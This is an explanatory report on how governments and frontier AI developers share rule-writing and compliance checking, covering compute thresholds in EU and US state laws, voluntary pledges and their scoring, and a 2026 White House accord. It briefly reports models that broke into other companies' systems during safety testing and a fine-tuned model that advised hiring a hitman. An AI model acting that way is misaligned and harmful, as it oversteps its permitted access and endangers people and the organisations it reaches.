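# How governments and industry can jointly regulate advanced AI and check compliance

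## What joint regulation of advanced AI means

In joint regulation of advanced AI, governments and the companies that build the most capable AI systems share the work of making rules for those systems and checking whether the companies follow them. The division of work ranges from companies making promises while officials only watch to an authority writing the rules itself after asking the companies for advice. Most of what governments now use or debate falls between these two.

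In this report, advanced AI means frontier models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing systems. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology. Because the most advanced system one year is ordinary the next, laws usually identify frontier models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier developer is a company that trains these models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

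Many frontier developers have a safety framework, a written plan for assessing severe risks and deciding which safeguards those risks require. A typical framework names a few dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It describes the evaluations the developer will run, which are tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. It also lists the safeguards that must be in place before a model with a given level of capability reaches customers. The developer writes the framework and can change it unless the law restricts this.

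### Why governments involve the companies

Officials know much less about frontier models than the people who build them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) attributes this gap to how developers make and guard the models. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart, test it, and use public knowledge of physics or biology to predict what it will do. Patents have also forced many inventors to disclose how their technology works. Private companies, however, build frontier models under trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements, and university laboratories cannot reproduce the largest of them. Even developers that publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) often keep their data and methods secret. On Hadfield's account, governments therefore rely largely on what companies have chosen to tell them.

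Apart from the problem of secrecy, developers do not fully understand their own models. Programmers write the rules of conventional software, so engineers can trace a failure in an aircraft's autopilot to particular lines of code. A learning algorithm develops a frontier model's operations by trial and error, and no one can read the result as they would read lines of code. Hadfield gives the example of a publicly available model that received further training on insecure computer code. It then produced insecure code, as expected, but it also advised a user who was unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

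In *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, Black (2002) accepts that a government cannot know an industry as well as the industry knows itself, but also argues that no single actor has all the knowledge needed to solve a complex problem. A frontier developer knows its training data and test results, for example, but not what will happen once hospitals, banks and millions of people use the model for their own purposes. Involving developers in regulation can narrow the gap between what they know and what officials know, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody has.

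Developers also have little reason to volunteer what they know. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, make the same assumption about firms in general, arguing that a firm left alone will neither bear the full cost of protecting the public nor reveal its superior knowledge of how to do it. Regulators therefore need the companies' help but also need to monitor them, in both cases largely because the companies know more. As a modest first step, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023 that developers register their most advanced models with the government and disclose in confidence the models' size, training data, test results and known risks. Developers would not have to meet any safety standard to register.

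The gap widens over time, and a law can start to become outdated before it is adopted, as the EU's AI Act did. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, modelling it on product-safety law, with rules for particular uses of AI. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a general-purpose product that didn't fit any single use, so legislators had to add requirements for such models late in the process.

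A legislature can protect itself against this by writing the law in general terms. Schuett and colleagues compare a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that prescribes a particular testing protocol or training method. Developers and inspectors can both tell whether a company has followed the rule, but the law still requires the old method if a better one is found, and companies may fall into box-ticking. A principle still applies when methods change, but it leaves developers less certain of their duties and costs more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles under close oversight, building up the regulator's expertise quickly, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge becomes more settled.

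Their recommendation depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. This is partly plausible, since a restaurant inspector can judge a kitchen without being able to cook. But an official who could not design a sound test for biological risk may also fail to notice that a developer's test is poor. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be preferable if their assumptions fail.

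### Writing, checking and punishing

A thermostat has a set temperature, a thermometer and a switch, and it is useless without any one of them. Black draws on the same idea from cybernetics, the study of control systems, in asking what regulation consists of. Any system of control must set a standard, gather information and modify behaviour. In a regime for frontier models this comes down to writing the rule, checking whether developers follow it, and punishing violations. (Punishing is the narrowest of these terms, since advice, rewards and bad publicity also change behaviour.)

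Article 4a of the European Union's audiovisual directive is an example of joint regulation. It requires member states to encourage codes of conduct in the audiovisual industry. The codes must state their objectives clearly and provide for regular, independent monitoring and effective enforcement with proportionate sanctions. They must also be broadly acceptable to the main stakeholders, which gives the industry some bargaining power over their content.

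The usual kinds of regulation divide this work differently. Under self-regulation, companies write, check and enforce their own rules. Under direct regulation, the state writes detailed rules, inspects for compliance and punishes breaches. Scholars often call this "command and control". According to Black, critics fault it for crude instruments, too little knowledge, weak implementation, and poor motivation on both sides. She adds that many of these critics are attacking a caricature, and that how closely real regulation matches it is an empirical question.

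Co-regulation and meta-regulation lie between self-regulation and direct government regulation, and are easily confused. Under co-regulation, companies help write or check the rules, usually a common text for a whole industry, and the law requires or backs the result. Under meta-regulation, the state supervises how firms regulate themselves, and each firm may have its own rules. According to Parker's *Meta-regulation* (2002), the essential duty of companies is to evaluate and report on their self-regulation so that an agency can determine whether it serves the law's objectives. In the best-known version, according to *What is meta-regulation?*, a business develops its own rules and submits them to the regulator for approval. One statute can combine co-regulation, such as a code of practice that developers and officials draft together, with meta-regulation, such as a legal duty to keep a safety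 framework that an authority reviews.

Private regulation can be as strict as state regulation. Grabosky (2017), in a chapter also called *Meta-regulation*, points out that professional associations in some countries grant and revoke the licence to practise medicine, so a private body can end a doctor's career. He also notes that a state can order a company to obtain an independent auditor's certificate or to carry insurance. This gives part of the checking to outsiders but keeps the duty itself in law.

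Suppose everyone accepts the rule that developers must not release a model that gives serious help with biological attacks unless safeguards are adequate. The table shows how four arrangements typically divide the work, though actual laws vary in the details.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The developer, in its safety framework | The developer; outsiders see what it chooses to publish | No authority; customers, investors, staff and the press may react |
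| Mandatory reporting | The legislature writes the duty to report; the developer still decides what "serious" and "adequate" mean | The developer runs the evaluations; an authority or the public reads the reports | An authority or court, for a missing or false report; the release itself may remain lawful |
| Legally backed code of practice | The legislature sets a general duty; developers, officials and outside experts draft the detail | The developer keeps the evidence; an authority reviews it, sometimes with an independent auditor | An authority or court, for breach of the general duty |
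| Licence | The legislature or an authority sets the conditions for permission | An authority, before release, mostly on evidence from the developer | An authority refuses or withdraws permission; it or a court penalises release without permission |

The effect of this rule depends almost entirely on what "serious" and "adequate" mean. Suppose a developer's evaluations find that a new model helps untrained people with some of the steps towards making a dangerous pathogen, but not the hardest one. The developer concludes that this is not serious help and wants to release the model. If it has only made a voluntary commitment, it has kept its word by its own reading, and no further review follows. Under a reporting law, it must disclose the finding truthfully but may then release the model. Under a code of practice, an authority can ask why the developer's reading of "serious" differs from the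 one in the code, probably after the release. Under a licence, the developer cannot release the model until officials agree.

The further down the table an arrangement is, the more power the authority has and the better it needs to understand the evidence. An official who must decide whether to approve a release has to interpret evaluations that the applicant designed and ran. Licensing therefore gives the state the decision while the knowledge stays with developers. The more the state relies on them for that knowledge, the greater the danger of regulatory capture, in which the process comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

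### Requiring companies to plan

Management-based regulation, as Coglianese and Lazer call it, legally requires a firm to plan and document how it will manage its risks, without dictating the methods or the result. This requires less expertise from the regulator. They distinguish it from two older approaches by the point at which the state intervenes. Technical standards, or "technology-based" regulation, govern how a firm acts, for instance by requiring a particular filter on a chimney. Outcome targets, or "performance-based" regulation, limit what comes out of the chimney and let the firm choose how to meet the limit. Management-based regulation applies earlier, when the firm is planning. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe the government as a meta-regulator, which directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge how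 well they do it.

Food safety is their clearest example. American law had long required inspectors to look at and smell carcasses in meat plants, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is nearly useless for detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to follow a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The firm lists the hazards at each stage of processing, identifies the points where it can remove or reduce them, and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also decides how and how often to monitor those limits, plans what to do if one is breached, and keeps records. The firm chooses the limits and procedures without advance approval, but government inspectors can examine its plan and records and take samples. The firm breaks the law if its plan falls short of the requirements or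 if it ships contaminated food.

A safety framework has much the same structure, with dangerous capabilities in place of microbes and evaluations in place of thermometers. Whether this similarity justifies the same kind of law depends on the conditions under which Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to work better than the alternatives. If the government can measure the harm cheaply, an outcome target will usually work, because firms can then find the least costly way to meet it. If firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, the government can identify a good method and require every firm to use it. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when the harm is hard to measure cheaply and firms differ or their technology is changing.

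Frontier models fit the first half of this well. The result that matters in the biological example is the absence of an attack, which a regulator cannot wait for attacks to measure, and evaluations before release measure it only indirectly. Frontier AI also easily fits the second half, because Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as heterogeneous if its technology changes quickly, even if its firms are alike. Frontier developers are few and have much in common in their methods, unlike the scattered, dissimilar firms of the chemical or food industries. The argument does not cover every part of a developer's work. Protecting a model's weights from theft draws on established computer security, so a technical standard may work there.

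Coglianese and Lazer argue that compulsory planning can change what a firm does because looking for risks costs money, and a firm left to choose will not look where it expects little private gain. Once the law has forced it to pay for the search, the firm may find some precautions worth adopting in its own interest. Others will benefit the public but cost the firm more than they return, and a duty to plan gives it no reason to adopt those. The regulator may have to require the firm to carry out its plan as well.

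American laws differ on whether firms must follow their own plans. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans to use less of them and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plans, but firms need not follow the plans and the public cannot read them. The federal rules on chemical accidents, which came after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people, are stricter. The 1992 worker-safety rule makes firms analyse the hazards of each process, certify their operating procedures every year and undergo a compliance audit every three years. Under a companion rule to protect the public, environmental inspectors can arrive unannounced and check whether a firm has followed its own plan.

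Supporters of the approach make modest claims for it. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash think that it deserves more use, but doubt that its benefits are large or reliable enough to make it the main means of environmental protection. Fiona Simon is more critical. In *Meta-Regulation in Practice*, which draws on a seventeen-year study of the Australian energy industry, she argues that the theory of meta-regulation relies on questionable assumptions about how moral and rational the participants are. Coglianese (2020) reviewed her book under the title *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, which suggests that the fault lay instead with the state, for leaving firms to regulate themselves and then neglecting to supervise them.

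A law like the Massachusetts one would require a frontier developer to write a safety framework for biological risk, but would leave it free to release a model even if the release violated that framework. A law like the chemical-accident one would let an inspector check whether the release complied with the framework. That check would achieve little if the developer had set its threshold for "serious help" so high that no model was likely to reach it, so the regulator must be able to reject inadequate frameworks as well as punish developers for violating them.

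## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Legislators have to decide which developers must keep an adequate safety framework. They can base this on a model's training compute, its measured capabilities, the company's revenue or research spending, or an authority's decision to designate a particular model or company. Existing laws start from compute. The American laws also use revenue, and the EU's law gives the authority some discretion.

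The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the first of three similar state laws on frontier models, has useful criteria for such definitions. Every year the state's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that a definition will apply, how complicated that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Definitions based on compute meet these criteria fairly well because developers plan large training runs in advance, though outsiders often have to estimate the figure. Revenue is even simpler to assess. Definitions based on capability meet the criteria poorly, since nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it exists.

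### Thresholds in Europe and the United States

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's draft guidance had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must also assess and reduce. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, notes that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, may exempt a model above this threshold or cover one below it.

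California, New York and Illinois set their training compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher than the EU AI Act's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definitions almost word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one template. All three define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that most of California's requirements apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue tests.

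| Law | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, images or video | Indicates a general-purpose model, with basic duties for its provider |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumes systemic risk and adds safety duties |
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP | Makes the company a frontier developer, with lighter duties |
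| California, New York, Illinois | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Makes it a large frontier developer, with heavier duties |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws reach any developer whose models are available in the three states, wherever the developer is based. New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research.

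Legislators changed the test for large companies before passing the final laws. The California State Assembly (2025) lists raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate defined large developers by spending instead. It covered those that had trained a frontier model with more than $5 million of compute and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. Revenue is easier to find in a company's accounts, but it measures sales. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and earn almost nothing in its first year. The earlier New York test would have covered it at once, but under the final laws it would not face the heavier duties until its revenue passed the threshold.

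### Estimating training compute

Engineers commonly estimate the compute for a model's main training run with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula includes only those.

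A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

This passes the EU's line for systemic risk but is only about an eighth of the American figure. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens needs

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

and passes both.

After the original training run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected data, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. All three state laws expressly add the compute used for both to that of the original run. Under a recital to the EU AI Act, the total includes all computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The recital gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning isn't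 listed, but it fits the description.

Compute used in the later stages of training can decide whether the law applies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported that industry observers put these stages at 10 to 20 per cent of a model's total training compute, and that many expected the share to rise. If the main run takes 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, just under the American threshold, and the later stages make up 20 per cent of the total, the total is 1.125 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

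Other items are harder to classify. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute that generated synthetic training data, or count work twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. They also ask about experiments that failed to improve the model and models that keep learning after release. The EU recital settles how to treat synthetic data, but the state laws do not mention it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with nearly identical laws could still answer such questions differently, and that developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

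### What a compute threshold misses

The 10^26 threshold for training compute was a rough proxy from the start. It appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and most of its supporters meant it to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models above this threshold are especially likely to be catastrophic. They argue that the proxy works only as long as training compute remains the main source of a model's abilities, though they don't object to proxies in general.

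More efficient training weakens that link. If a better method cut the compute needed by two thirds, a developer could reproduce the larger model in the example with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The new model would be just as capable but would fall below the American threshold.

Distillation has a similar effect. A developer uses a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final version left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A company that distils its own frontier model remains a frontier developer, although most of its duties concern the large model, not the small copy. The law does not cover a company that distils someone else's model and trains none of its own above the threshold.

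A model can also perform better by using more compute when it answers, which none of these thresholds count. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons about a question before answering and generally does better the longer it reasons. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

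Firms that modify another company's model are hard to classify because someone else supplied most of the compute. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a firm becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For the smaller model in the example, that means more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP. California's definition appears to require that a frontier developer itself use enough compute to reach 10^26 FLOP. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A version of SB 1047 that the California State Assembly analysed was stricter, and covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model.

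All these rules are based on the assumption that a modification matters roughly in proportion to the compute it uses. Hadfield's example of a model that recommended a hitman after training on insecure code suggests otherwise, because such training takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally better than the EU's rules do. They apply from the start of training, even if no one outside the company ever uses the model, and they require large developers to assess the risks of internal use. New York's law applies only if the model is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model that a company kept to speed up its own research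 might therefore never meet the definition.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as compute gets cheaper. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. After Illinois passed its law in 2026, Crowell & Moring still put the number at a handful, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. These figures are uncertain because developers seldom publish their training compute.

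If the projections are right, fairly ordinary models will soon meet the 10^26 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that regulators, who have few technical staff, would then spread their attention over systems that pose no unusual risk. The revenue test limits this problem in the United States, because one large company may account for many of the models.

### Using measured capability

A law could instead cover any model that gives serious help with biological attacks, however much compute went into it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this makes a poor trigger, although it is closer to what legislators care about. Experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when developers find them hardest to assess. The trigger would also discourage testing, since a developer that didn't look for biological risk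 wouldn't find out that the law applied to it.

Capability is a more useful criterion once the law already covers a developer because of its compute or revenue. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they define and assess capability thresholds. Because these developers are already covered, they cannot avoid the law by failing to test their models.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

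Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies based on their spending. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they suggest that a legislature could count only spending on compute.

They base their argument on a comparison between drug and bank regulation. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. A frontier model with hundreds of millions of users resembles a bank's product, because its safety depends on how the developer monitors and protects it every day.

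Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable autonomous agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has such information. The two could be dangerous together even if each is tolerable alone.

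A company-based law also doesn't need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, so a law that requires a report with each release has to separate major changes from minor ones. SB 53 requires reports on "substantially modified" versions and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what qualifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest requiring disclosures at regular intervals instead, along with a report before any major decision that is likely to add substantial capability or risk. The duty would be the same whether the company called a system a new model or an update.

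The state laws already base regulation partly on the company rather than the model. A company is covered if it trains a single model using more than 10^26 FLOP, its revenue determines how heavy its duties are, and some of those duties concern how it governs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a mixed trigger of this kind could be a sensible intermediate step.

Dropping the compute test entirely might not make the law much simpler. The sample definition of advanced AI research refers to abilities comparable to "typical human cognition", which lawyers could dispute as easily as the meaning of training compute. Outsiders would also struggle to verify how much a private company plans to spend. Evasion is less of a worry, because there are so few companies at the frontier that attempts should be easy to spot. A developer might divide its research among subsidiaries, but banking regulators already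 use common-control tests against such arrangements, and the state laws add affiliates' revenue together.

### Small firms and open-weight models

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that a spending threshold misses small firms with dangerous models. If the ability to help make biological weapons spread to models well behind the frontier, they think regulating the biggest spenders would still be necessary but no longer sufficient. They admit they have no very good answer. A separate regime might work while only a manageable number of firms had such models. If the number grew too large, governments might consider restricting who can possess the models, but that would seriously reduce liberty, and its results would be doubtful unless other countries cooperated. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in resilient critical infrastructure. The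 California Legislature acknowledged the same gap in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation.

Open-weight models could bring that situation closer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy, change and run it, and the developer cannot recall it or see how people use it. But outsiders can also study the model without the developer's permission, which makes officials less dependent on what companies tell them. The state laws do not exempt open weights. They define deployment to include making a model available for modification and copying, so publishing the weights carries the same duties as selling access. The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

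Neither approach does much about what happens to the model afterwards. Suppose a start-up with no revenue downloads an open-weight model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and spends another 10^24 FLOP training it on virology data. In Europe the start-up does not become a provider, because it has used less than a third of the original compute. In the United States it is far below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The original developer may have met all its obligations.

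An authority with the power to designate models could cover a model that the thresholds miss, and the AI Office has some discretion of this kind. An earlier version of California's SB 53 included a related power, which let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed it. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature decides whether to make them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it begins to implement the law. The federal government has given an official more discretion. According to Crowell & Moring, an executive order created a voluntary regime for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold.

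Discretion lets officials respond to distillation or better training methods without waiting for a new statute. But developers can't be sure before training whether the law will apply to them, and companies can lobby officials for exemptions. Officials also have to learn that a dangerous model exists before they can designate it, and the thresholds don't require the start-up in the example to tell them.

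## Relying on companies' voluntary commitments

Once a government has decided which developers matter most, it can legislate or ask them for voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no statute requires a company to make or keep. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for governing AI, from oversight of sentencing tools in American courts to the EU AI Act, and considered frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. He included them because he thought they were the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems. The EU's law and the state laws now cover some of the same conduct, but much of what developers do about severe risks still depends on these promises.

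Companies can make promises quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by July seven developers had told the White House how they would test and protect their next models. The EU AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, was still about a year from entering into force.

Voluntary commitments also let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal without designing everything around legal risk, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* If companies publish what they tried, competitors can copy it and legislators can require it. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, two years before California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

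One weakness of voluntary commitments is that vague wording lets a developer decide for itself whether it has kept its promise, as in the earlier example about biological attacks. Even if the terms are well defined, outsiders may never see the test results. A developer that keeps its promise might also lose months of sales while a rival that promised nothing releases a similar model, leaving the public little safer. And because the developer wrote the promise, it can rewrite it once keeping it becomes expensive. Wang and colleagues add that a company can sign a pledge, change nothing, and still give the impression of having acted.

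### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies made eight promises. They would have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and would share information about risks with governments and one another. They would guard unreleased model weights against theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They would also study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

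The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it did not cover GPT-4 or other products already in use. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The companies meant to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. In the fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised to develop an executive order and pursue legislation. President Biden issued the order that October and President Trump later rescinded it, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

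The second large pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was international. Sixteen companies signed it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company would set its own thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable, and it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. By late 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

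### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how far companies had kept their 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each one. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal model weights. A company earned the point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76 per cent. The whole team then settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

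The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signatories were already doing. If so, some of the high scores reflect practices that predate the commitments.

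Companies scored highest on marking the origin of sound and images, at 92 per cent. However, half of them made no models that produce either, and many of these got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which Wang and colleagues put at 17 per cent in their abstract and 23 per cent in their results. Palantir's score accounts for the difference, since the text lists it among eleven companies with zero but the table of scores gives it full marks. By either figure, most companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising.

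Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others in private and scored zero on them. The figures therefore do not mean that companies broke nearly half their promises. Private compliance is most likely for security, because describing defences in detail may help a thief, though at least one company published enough to earn each security point. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise. Almost a year and a half after the first signatures, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had undertaken to do.

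Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also recommend tailoring pledges to each company's role, since some signatories mostly did not develop models and had few weights to protect. Companies would also be required to report their progress publicly, for instance after six months.

### The White House Accord of 2026

By August 2026, three large developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and then Meta) had each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Basu (2026), in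 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the one-page document formalised self-regulation as Washington's response to the safety failures. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

The accord has four layers of controls, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials and the companies met and agreed on the first ones. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives these deadlines, which are listed below beside the promises.

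| Layer | What each company promised | First dates | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Which results are dangerous and how to respond |
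| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire and what to show them |
| Independent board committee | To oversee the work, receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What to do after a bad report |

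The internal team and the outside auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it sets a threshold for danger that no model is likely to reach, an auditor might find the controls working perfectly, and the company would have kept its promise.

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says it does not define who may act as auditor. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), those meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow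 AI development.

Under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, but companies do not have to publish them or send them to the government. The accord is therefore weaker on disclosure than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports on models, but stronger on oversight, because the 2023 commitments did not provide for anyone to check whether companies kept them.

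The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, though a company that misleads the public about its promises may face action under other laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says includes many of the same principles. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

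### Voluntary testing before release

Unlike the accord, a separate arrangement gives officials access to the models themselves if the developer agrees. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary regime for examining frontier models before their release, and in early August the administration presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The administration does not plan to publish it, so what is publicly known comes largely from people familiar with the briefing.

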